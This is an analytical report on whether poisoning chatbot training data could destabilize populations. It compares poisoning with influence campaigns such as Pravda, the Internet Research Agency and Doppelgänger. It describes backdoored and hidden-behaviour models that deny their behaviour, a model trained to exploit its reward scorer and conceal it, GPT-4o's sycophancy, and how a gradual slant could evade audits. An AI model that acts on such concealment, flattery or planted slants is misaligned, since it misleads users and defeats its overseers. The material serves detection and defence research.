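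To increase that number, poisoning would probably have to change how a chatbot treats people in general. That behavior comes largely from fine-tuning, which the developer controls. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, one update raised the share of acceptable replies from 27 to 92 percent. A developer can evidently change this behavior a great deal, and can make it much worse by mistake. A developer that trains its model too heavily on users' approval seems a likelier source of widespread harm than a propagandist who publishes material online.

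The best argument for taking the possibility seriously is that some vulnerable people may already be close to the point where the feedback loop sustains itself. If so, even a slightly more agreeable or more alarming chatbot could push them past it, and a popular chatbot would have many such users. Nobody knows how many people are that close, and nobody has shown that planted text could change a finished commercial model in this way.

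Ordinary rates of illness give some idea of the scale. If 3 percent of people experience psychosis, and first episodes are spread evenly over 60 adult years, a country with 50 million adults would see

50,000,000 × 0.03 ÷ 60 = 25,000 first episodes a year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots already bring on 250, or 1 percent, of the 25,000 new cases of psychosis each year in a country of 50 million adults, and that a poisoned model raised that number to 2,500. The country would have 2,250 more patients a year, an increase of 9 percent. That would be a grave harm and a heavy burden on psychiatric services, but it would affect one adult in about 22,000. If one adult in a hundred became psychotic within a year, the country would have 500,000 new cases, 20 times the normal number.

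An increase of 9 percent might go unnoticed, because referrals and diagnoses change from year to year for many reasons. Shah and Morrin note that population studies have not yet established how often chatbot-related psychosis occurs. Without that baseline, doctors who saw more patients than usual could not tell whether a chatbot was responsible, let alone whether someone had tampered with it.

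## Whether poisoning would be noticed and traced

The developer could catch poisoning first, by checking the text before training or testing the model before release. After release, users and outside researchers would have to notice strange answers. Doctors would see only the last effects, in their patients. Working out who poisoned the chatbot is usually harder than detecting the poisoning.

### Checks on the training data

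A developer can delete planted text that it finds before training, but the usual filters do not check for deception. A developer can also block a source, as Tilde did with the Pravda network, but only after someone has exposed it. The Pravda sites aimed at Western countries had been publishing for more than seven months before the French service VIGINUM described them.

People can also overlook large flaws in data they made themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of models with hidden behaviors to test how well auditors could uncover them. In one kind of training data, an average of 11.2 percent of the examples taught the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. The researchers discovered the error only after the finished models began adding invented user replies to their answers. The error was accidental, and the dataset was tiny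 compared with a crawl of the web.

### Tests of the finished model

Most published detectors look for backdoors. Microsoft's 2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has a model write without being given a question, because it may repeat poisoned text it memorized. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20 percent. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters.

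*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model with a hidden behavior connected with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote freely was related to it. This suggests that some poisoned models seldom produce the telltale text, though the paper did not test the whole scanner.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that an auditor could inspect the weights and knew what kind of misbehavior to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. No method they tested found every backdoor. One method ranked about 24,000 words and word pieces by how often each caused the misbehavior, and the real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list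 themselves, so the result shows how well the method recognizes a trigger that it tries, not how often it would try the right one.

Researchers can also look inside a model while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Patterns of internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers used the trigger to find those patterns, and a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know the trigger.

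Another approach is to check each prompt as it arrives. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector for small add-ons that modify a model. It blocked 98.49 percent of prompts that contained a trigger and let through 96.59 percent of ordinary ones. That would still cause a lot of trouble in a popular chatbot. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, then out of every million prompts the detector would block about

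1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9659) = 34,100

harmless ones in order to stop a single harmful one.

These detectors are of limited use against the untriggered poisoning that the claim about populations depends on, because there is no trigger to find. The nearest case in the ToxScreen collection is a group of models that wrote negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. Hughes and colleagues consider this the hardest of their attacks to detect, since the auditor has to suspect the right person first. But models trained to be negative, in general or about that person, scored up to 10 percent differently from clean copies on a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer with a clean copy might notice the difference.

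Auditors can question a model at length and look for anything odd, instead of searching for a trigger. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams then examined the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it.

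People who have learned the secret cannot repeat such an exercise, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated it. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it usually denied when asked. One behavior was subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a propagandist would want. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best extra tool used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Tools for inspecting the model's internals generally helped less. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 percent, depending on how the researchers had trained the suspect model.

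A slant that appeared only on certain subjects was easy to miss. Some of the models were skeptical of AI regulation only when a specific law came up. In one set of tests, ordinary questioning revealed this slant in 1 of 16 attempts, while the best tools revealed it in 15.

These rates are only a rough guide to how often an audit would catch poisoning. They may be too high, because every model had something to find and the investigator had ten guesses. The researchers also trained each behavior in directly, which may leave clearer traces than scattered web pages would. But the rates may also be too low, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's best models are much more capable. Even a good audit of a model's answers can miss damage to its decisions, as the game with capital cities showed.

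With ordinary questioning, the investigator identified one kind of sycophancy, deferring to users who were wrong, in only 17 of 64 attempts. OpenAI's tests had missed a similar fault in a real product in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The episode is a fair test of how quickly people notice when a popular chatbot starts to behave badly, although nobody had attacked the model.

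OpenAI traced the sycophancy to the later stages of training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Automated tests before the release looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and liked it, which is not surprising, since it flattered them. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were favorable, and later called that the wrong decision.

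| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | Released the update |
| April 26–27 | Monitored use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on April 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the problem |
| April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI made a first fix about three days after the release began and had withdrawn the update within about five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's review gives no figure for how many of them used the faulty version, but the number was probably very large.

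VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of the model's sycophancy and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. Outsiders could also judge the model against OpenAI's published specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly went against that specification.

A poisoned model might be harder to spot than the sycophantic one. The sycophancy appeared suddenly and affected conversations on all kinds of subjects, and users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. Text planted in pretraining would take effect in a new model, when users expect the answers to change. OpenAI also had a better version to go back to, but if several generations of a model had trained on the same planted text, the earlier ones might have the same fault.

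OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, but it withdrew an update only when the behavior became obvious.

### Telling a slant from ordinary error

Chatbots make so many ordinary mistakes that a small slant could go unnoticed among them. In October 2026 the Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that about 14 percent of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and about 6 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

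The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with answers from the website and found them similar. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate audit, found that 29 percent of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Without the incomplete or unclear answers, the figure was 12 percent, close to the one NPR reported.

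In one answer, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Someone who relied on them could have lost the chance to vote, but the wrong deadlines alone are not evidence of tampering.

Suppose tampering raised a chatbot's error rate from 14 to 15 percent. An auditor would need about 19,000 answers from the clean version and another 19,000 from the altered one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Software can collect that many answers far more easily than pollsters can survey that many people. But someone has to know the right answer to every question, and outsiders may not have a clean version to test. Comparing rival products would not help, because they ordinarily differ by much more than one percentage point.

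The direction of the errors is more informative. Suppose ordinary mistakes favored each of two sides in 7 percent of answers, and tampering raised the figure for one side to 8 percent. An auditor who counted the errors on each side could detect the tampering with only about 12,000 answers in total, without a clean version of the chatbot for comparison. But real mistakes are seldom so evenly balanced. For example, outdated web pages might favor politicians who were already in office, even if nobody planted them.

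### Whether a large effect could stay hidden

One argument against the claim that poisoning a chatbot's training could destabilize a country is that a change reaching enough people to do so would be easy to notice.

Some invented numbers show why the argument is appealing. Suppose that each person who gets a poisoned answer has a one-in-a-million chance of recognizing that something is wrong and reporting it publicly. The chance that nobody does so is

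(1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.00005 if the answer reaches 10 million people, and

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90 if it reaches 100,000.

Someone would almost certainly report the widely seen answer, but probably not the rarely seen one. In practice, a single report can get lost among thousands of ordinary complaints, but the GPT-4o update still fits this pattern. Narrow falsehoods can last longer. About two years passed between the invention of the fake disease bixonimania and *Nature*'s report that chatbots had described it as real.

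A narrow slant usually reaches few people. Anthropic told NPR that about one in 10,000 American Claude conversations during one week in September 2026 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A slant confined to such requests could matter in a very close election, but it would not stop a society from working.

The main objection to the calculation is that it assumes someone could recognize a bad answer. Poisoning could slant many answers slightly, so that each might be defensible and only the average of thousands would be off. An individual user never sees that average. Commercial chatbots give more favorable answers about China in Chinese, a real slant that is hard to see one answer at a time.

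A slant that also grew slowly could escape developers who compared each new model only with the last one. Suppose it grew by half a percentage point with each version. After ten versions it would have reached five points, but no single step would stand out. The number of answers needed to detect a difference rises roughly with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one step would take about

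(5 ÷ 0.5)² = 100

times as many answers as detecting the whole change. Developers could therefore catch a slow slant by keeping old models and regularly putting the same questions to old and new ones. It would be harder to interpret the result. A fair answer about a war may change from one year to the next, and people disagree about what a neutral answer to many political questions would be.

The objection refutes the claim that poisoning would always be noticed, but it gives much less support to the idea of mass destabilization. Panic requires sudden, widely shared alarm, which is the opposite of a slow, slight slant. A small increase in sycophancy could conceivably harm some vulnerable users without attracting attention, but planted web text is unlikely to cause such an increase. Gradual changes in opinion or trust are the most plausible result. Even these changes would require the attacker's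 text to get into one model after another and survive each round of fine-tuning.

### Four things to prove

Suppose that someone does notice a change. To blame a foreign state for poisoning the chatbot, investigators would have to establish four things:

1. Who published the text.
2. That the model learned it.
3. That it caused the behavior.
4. That a state intended this.

The investigation of the Pravda network shows that good evidence of who published a text is possible. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) started from a single French-language site. Four similar sites aimed at other countries had the same design, the same page structure and the same internet address, on a server in Russia. The investigators then found 41 more sites, mostly named after Ukrainian cities, with the same browser icon and closely related addresses. Those addresses led to another 147 sites for Russian and Ukrainian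 audiences, the oldest from 2013, which brought the total to

5 + 41 + 147 = 193.

Unrelated sites can share a server or a design, but they are unlikely to have so many features in common.

Later that month VIGINUM linked the network to TigerWeb, a web design firm in Russian-occupied Crimea. Old copies of some of the earliest sites credited the firm with "development and technical support", and even older copies showed an email address belonging to its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. A year later DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) confirmed the connection, citing TigerWeb's logo on saved copies of two of the sites and an online review of the firm left by one of them. The evidence is strong because it comes from several sources that other people can check.

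It is much less clear whether any commercial model learned from the network's articles during training. Their presence in Common Crawl does not prove that one did, and neither do citations in chatbots' answers, which come from web retrieval. Developers could search their training data for the articles, but outsiders usually cannot.

A model can also learn a text without that text causing a particular answer. The most convincing test is to remove the text, retrain the model and check whether the behavior stops. When Sheshadri and colleagues did this with their faulty examples, the share of responses flagged for invented user replies in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 percent to 0.6 percent, and the few remaining flags were false alarms. Only the developer of a large commercial model could run this test on it, and doing so would be very expensive.

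Even a developer with full access may struggle to isolate a cause. OpenAI initially thought that each of several changes "may have played a part" in GPT-4o's sycophancy. Outsiders had less information. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator obtained what appeared to be the model's system prompts from before and after OpenAI withdrew the update, and suggested that the differences explained the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the system prompt as an emergency measure, so some of those differences may have been part of the fix.

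Two incidents in 2025 involving Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, show why investigators should rule out internal causes before suspecting an attack. On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user had asked about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the television channel CNBC got similar replies from Grok, so the problem was not just a few faked screenshots.

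The replies stopped within hours. More than a day later, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt and bypassed its review process, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised to publish its system prompts from then on. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

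In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Adolf Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had accidentally restored old instructions. But outsiders could now read the published system prompt, which suggested another cause. Days earlier, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably also contributed. These explanations may all be partly right.

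If xAI's account is correct, there was no planted text to trace and no foreign publisher to find, though a researcher who saw only the replies could have suspected both. Outsiders cannot fully check the account, and a company may prefer to blame an unauthorized change or old code rather than its own decisions about how to train a chatbot. Grok's replies were also public, which helped people notice the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as thanking the "millions of users on X" who let it identify problems quickly. Most chatbot conversations are private, so a similar fault elsewhere could take longer to notice.

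Intent is the hardest of the four to prove. For the Pravda network, VIGINUM found similarities with Inforos, a group of websites run, according to the United States, by Russian military intelligence (the GRU). For example, both networks created few sites between late 2013 and late 2018, and then expanded again. Shevchenko had also worked for a company under the Russian-controlled government of Crimea. But VIGINUM could not formally establish a direct link between the two networks. It hypothesized that TigerWeb was working for an unidentified client.

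The Council of the European Union went further in July 2025. Its *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) imposed sanctions on Shevchenko, whom it held responsible for actions and policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation". The published reasons are a few sentences long and do not mention an order, a contract or a payment from Moscow. Governments may have secret evidence, but if so, the public has to take their conclusion on trust.

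The decision also concerns propaganda websites rather than chatbots. Even proof that the Russian government ordered the sites would not show that it wanted to influence what language models learn, let alone destabilize a population. Proof of those aims might have to come from internal documents, like the telegrams that decades later revealed the KGB's aims in its AIDS campaign.

The network kept operating after it was identified. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found it still active in April 2026, more than two years after VIGINUM's first report and nine months after the sanctions.

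## Comparison with cheaper influence operations

A government can mislead or frighten people abroad without poisoning a chatbot's training. It can copy a newspaper's website, invent a research institute, pay people to run fake social media accounts, or promote a chatbot built by its own country's companies. Russia has used the first three for years, and leaks, court papers and company investigations have revealed some of what it spent and achieved. Poisoning makes sense for an attacker only if it offers something these methods lack.

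### The Internet Research Agency

Before the 2016 US presidential election, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on social media. The agency was part of Project Lakhta, a larger effort funded mainly by companies under Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against the project's chief accountant, the operation's declared aim was to make Americans distrust political candidates and the political system. Such distrust is close to a collapse of trust, one of the four kinds of mass destabilization.

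According to the accountant's records, the project spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. Some of that money paid for work in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, so the American campaign cost less than these totals. Little of the money went to advertising. In the first half of 2018, Facebook and Instagram advertisements and paid Twitter activity cost about $84,000, under 1 percent of a proposed budget of more than $10 million. These are prosecutors' allegations, but they are based on the project's own accounts.

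Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds during the eight months before the election.

Eady and colleagues also checked whether the posts changed anyone's mind. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and compared changes in their answers with the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. The median user's feed contained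 no Russian posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favored Donald Trump.

The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions, polarization or votes. Their best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. The top of that interval would still not have decided the election. About 21 percent of American adults used Twitter, and a vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so if Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, the largest change in the national margin would be

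0.78 × 0.21 × 2 ≈ 0.33 points.

Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and Hillary Clinton needed all three. (The paper names Wisconsin as Trump's narrowest win, but Michigan was narrower.)

The study was not an experiment, and it covered only Twitter posts. Its results depend heavily on a few users with very full feeds, since one percent of 1,496 is only 15 people, and the same posts might have affected other people differently. The study also left out the other half of Russia's 2016 effort, in which military intelligence stole and leaked emails from the Democratic Party and Clinton's campaign. In *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), a podcast, the journalist Quinta Jurecic says the leak was arguably the more effective operation because it made headlines, and Rid, a historian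 of disinformation, agrees.

### Doppelgänger and its claims of success

Doppelgänger, which began in 2022, copied the websites of news organizations such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*. Each copy contained one planted story, while its other links led to the real site. Doppelgänger's main operator, a Moscow firm called the Social Design Agency (SDA), also posted comments on social media to bring readers to the copies. The SDA had just over 100 employees, according to Rid, who studied its leaked files. An FBI agent testified that it worked under the "direction and control" of Russia's presidential administration.

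The advertising figures suggest a small audience. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimated that the SDA's advertisements on Meta's platforms drew more than 123,000 clicks in the European Union after the EU sanctioned the firm in July 2023, and earned Meta at least $338,000. There was roughly one click for every 3,700 people in the EU, which has a population of about 450 million. Many more people saw the advertisements without clicking, and a click does not show that anyone believed the story.

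The SDA's own figures are far more impressive. According to VSquare, an investigative news site, a leaked report claimed that the firm's bots had posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That would be

33,900,000 ÷ 121 ≈ 280,000 comments a day.

The firm's records list eight "commentators" and one "bot farm operator". Eight people could not write 35,000 comments a day each, so either software produced nearly all of them or the number is exaggerated. Rid examined comments the SDA had logged and thought their uneven timing showed people working by hand, which makes exaggeration more likely.

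The firm also counted its own exposure as success. One of its spreadsheets listed 163 press reports about its work, and a promotional video for the Kremlin mentioned in its first sentence that Westerners had exposed the campaign and named it Doppelgänger. Rid concluded that the SDA's most important audience was its paying client, and that anxious Western coverage had helped the firm more than anything it did itself. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), which draws on more than 3,000 leaked documents, similarly found that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the SDA had used Western countermeasures to strengthen its position.

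Rid recommends that journalists and governments report soberly rather than keep quiet. He thinks shutting down the operators' websites and accounts does more good than describing how powerful the operators are.

A second leak, from 2026, shows the SDA turning to chatbots. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks that would influence search engines and language models. According to a document about Germany, the project had already created 200,000 web pages and aimed to "train" six AI platforms a month. An outsider cannot train a company's model on a monthly schedule, so the planners may have meant web search or been promising their client something they could not deliver. The journalists used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots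 had existed. This is good evidence that the project was real, but nobody has shown that any chatbot learned from it.

The same files include an example of how view counts can mislead. The SDA claimed 10.6 million views for a false story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in France, including about 2 million from 17 "project contractors" who shared it. Armenia has only about 3 million people, so most of those views must have come from abroad or from people who saw the story repeatedly. Pashinyan had to deny the story, but he won the June 2026 election decisively. Nobody knows how he would have done without the campaign, so it may still have changed some votes.

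Some of the operations in the files took place offline. In September 2025 a group left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centers in and around Paris. According to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), the internal report ended with a long list of news articles about the attack. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. An attack like this can frighten a community immediately and make the news that evening, without anyone having to ask a chatbot about it. Its lasting effect on relations between religious groups is unknown, though an analyst at Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki center that advises EU and NATO governments, predicted that such effects may take years to become visible.

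### Fake journalists and AI-written personas

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported that the company had closed accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The operators had used ChatGPT mostly for ordinary office work.

The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or midsize. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though few of a page's followers read any given article. The campaign used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft messages to editors, and write batches of social media comments. The comments attracted little attention.

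The fake author did not always have to fool an editor. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one outlet, the American site Daily Kos, said the author had posted in its community section, where anyone can publish without review. The Middle East Monitor, a British site that had published at least 21 of the articles, took down the author pages and did not respond to NPR.

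The Russian campaign ran a supposed research center in Latin America. Its local staff produced most of the material themselves and apparently did not know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to report to their superiors, but also to make fake documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that the Bolivian government had to issue a denial. The recording is closer to an attempt to frighten a population than most propaganda, but there is no measure of how many people heard or believed it.

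The campaign's widest success began when operators posed as a local education authority to schools in Peru and got at least one to hold an event featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news site reported the event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed barring Bandera's supporters from entering Poland. The operation succeeded mostly because it drew on a real quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

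The Breakout Scale rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4, while most campaigns it finds rate 1 or 2. A high rating can come from a politician's response or an official denial, so it doesn't show that the public believed anything. OpenAI also found that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they did not cause.

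Other investigations in 2026 found much weaker results for personas that depended on social media. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that posed as Americans and opposed new data centers. The company found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. A related group falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, and most of its posts got little or no response. OpenAI gave the two campaigns low ratings of 1 and 2, according to CyberScoop. The company has a stake in the subject because it builds data centers and was a target of the false claim, but low ratings don't obviously serve that interest.

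A Russia-linked think tank called IBI, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, did slightly better, at the low end of level 3. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, IBI listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. IBI's angry statement disputing press coverage of the findings did not address UNICEF's denial.

In all of these campaigns, people used AI to write for invented characters. The more worrying forecast is that software could run thousands of such characters by itself, each holding long conversations with real people. The persuasion trials make this plausible, because chatbots can shift the opinions of people who agree to talk to them. But a persona must first attract strangers' attention, and most of the campaigns failed to do that. The 2026 investigations measured how far posts spread, not what readers believed afterwards, so they neither confirm the forecast nor rule it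 out.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, gives AI some credit for the Iranian campaign. He told NPR that a few years earlier, such an operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would print. OpenAI emphasized that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI. These views are compatible, since AI could have improved the writing in a campaign that used an old method.

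### Supplying the chatbot

A chatbot's developer chooses the training data, the fine-tuning and the system prompt, and can change the answers at any time, so it doesn't need to sneak text into the training data. A state with influence over a developer could use all of these controls, and the chatbot would attract users on its own if it were good or cheap.

The US standards agency tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, partly for this reason. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it compared them with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers that echoed the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one model, DeepSeek V3.1, followed misleading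 party narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones.

The four-to-one ratio sounds worse than the rates do, because 95 percent of V3.1's English answers did not follow such narratives, even though the questions were about sensitive subjects that most conversations never touch. The difference between languages resembles what Waight and colleagues found in other companies' chatbots, so some of the slant may come from censored and state-written Chinese text rather than from an instruction to DeepSeek. The test measured only the answers, so it could not separate these causes.

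The tester isn't neutral either. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also criticized DeepSeek's performance and cost. The results could still be correct, but this is a reason to want the same test from researchers in a country without a leading AI company. NIST has since compared "CCP alignment" scores for other models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, which at least shows whether DeepSeek is unusual.

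DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign companies can build products on them. A November 2026 report from the US House of Representatives discussed American firms that do this. Their customers may not know which model they are using. But publishing the weights also weakens the developer's control. A firm that runs its own copy can write its own system prompt and, if it notices a slant, fine-tune the model to remove it. The developer cannot secretly change that copy later.

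A chatbot that openly favored a foreign government would also lose customers. Users already know that DeepSeek is Chinese, and they can infer from its refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre what to expect on similar subjects. A subtle bias that appeared only occasionally would be harder to notice but would also have less effect.

### The four methods compared

The table compares poisoning with the alternatives from the attacker's point of view, except in the last row, which covers how easily a defender can undo the damage. "No evidence" means no public case or measurement supports an answer.

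| | Training poisoning | Seeding of web search | Fake accounts and fronts | Control of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | No evidence for a campaign against a commercial chatbot | Probably low, but no reliable budget | About $12 million a year for all of Project Lakhta | Probably the highest, though sales may pay for it |
| Delay | Long, since a new model must be trained and released | Short | Short | Short once people use the product |
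| Control of the message | Weak | Weak, since the chatbot may rebut the page | Strong over the wording, weak over how others retell it | Strong, but weaker over copies that others run |
| Reach | No evidence | Only people who ask about the subject | Up to 32 million American Twitter users for the Internet Research Agency, very unevenly | Potentially every user |
| Measured effect on beliefs | No evidence | No evidence | No meaningful link in Eady and colleagues' study | Shifts in experiments with slanted chatbots, but no evidence for a state's product |
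| Risk of exposure | No evidence | High for a large network | High | The developer is known, but a slant may not be |
| Ease of reversal | Hard | Easy for one site, harder for a claim that many sites repeat | Accounts are easy to remove, but operators return | Users can switch, and firms can retrain open models |

Poisoning has the most gaps in the table because no state is known to have successfully poisoned a commercial chatbot. The missing entry for its risk of exposure, for example, could mean that such attacks are hard to detect or that nobody has carried one out. The other methods are better documented, but their measured effects on beliefs are small. The table's only large study of a real campaign, in the Internet Research Agency column, found almost no effect.

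The methods also overlap. The websites the SDA planned could reach people directly, appear in a chatbot's search results and end up in a training set. The Iranian campaign's articles could do the same, and a developer's filters would be less likely to remove them because they appeared on legitimate sites.

### Whether poisoning would be worth the trouble

Poisoning could have three advantages over the alternatives. The first is persistence. A company cannot easily remove a false claim from a model's weights, whereas a platform can delete a fake account in seconds. If the planted text stays on the web, the next model may learn the same claim. But fine-tuning may remove most of the effect, as it did in the largest model that Graf and colleagues tested.

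Poisoning a chatbot also appeals to an adversary because people who ignore an unfamiliar website may believe the same claim from a chatbot that has been right about recipes and tax forms. The Iranian operators sought similar trust by offering articles to established outlets, and they gained it without tampering with a model. They also knew exactly what readers would see, whereas someone who plants text in training data cannot know how a model will phrase the claim or whether its answers will contradict it.

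The third advantage is that poisoning may cost nothing extra. States already publish propaganda for readers, search engines and their own officials, and developers collect some of it as training data. China's state media seem to have influenced commercial chatbots in this way, perhaps without anyone intending it. A government can therefore get a little poisoning free while still running fake accounts. This is the most convincing of the three arguments, but it applies only to the propaganda that states already produce, such as praise for a leader or excuses for a war. Text meant to cause panic or delusion would be a separate project with its own costs and risks.

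The delay before poisoned text can affect a chatbot is a serious drawback for an operation with a deadline. The SDA dated its proposal for an imitation Armenian encyclopedia April 14, 2026, less than two months before the election. Text published that week could have appeared in search results before the vote, but would have had little chance of entering a new model's training, surviving fine-tuning and reaching Armenian voters in time. A state seeking a slow change in opinion might accept the delay, but it would have to guess which subjects will matter in a year or two.

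Uncertainty about whether an operation worked matters as much to contractors as to the state that pays them. A contractor can show its client screenshots, view counts and newspaper clippings, even if they prove little. It is much harder to show that a chatbot's answer came from planted text. But a dishonest contractor could also take credit for any answer that favors its client, as the Russian operators did with events they had not caused. Boasts in Kremlin documents about influencing AI are therefore weak evidence of success, even if the people who wrote them believed them.

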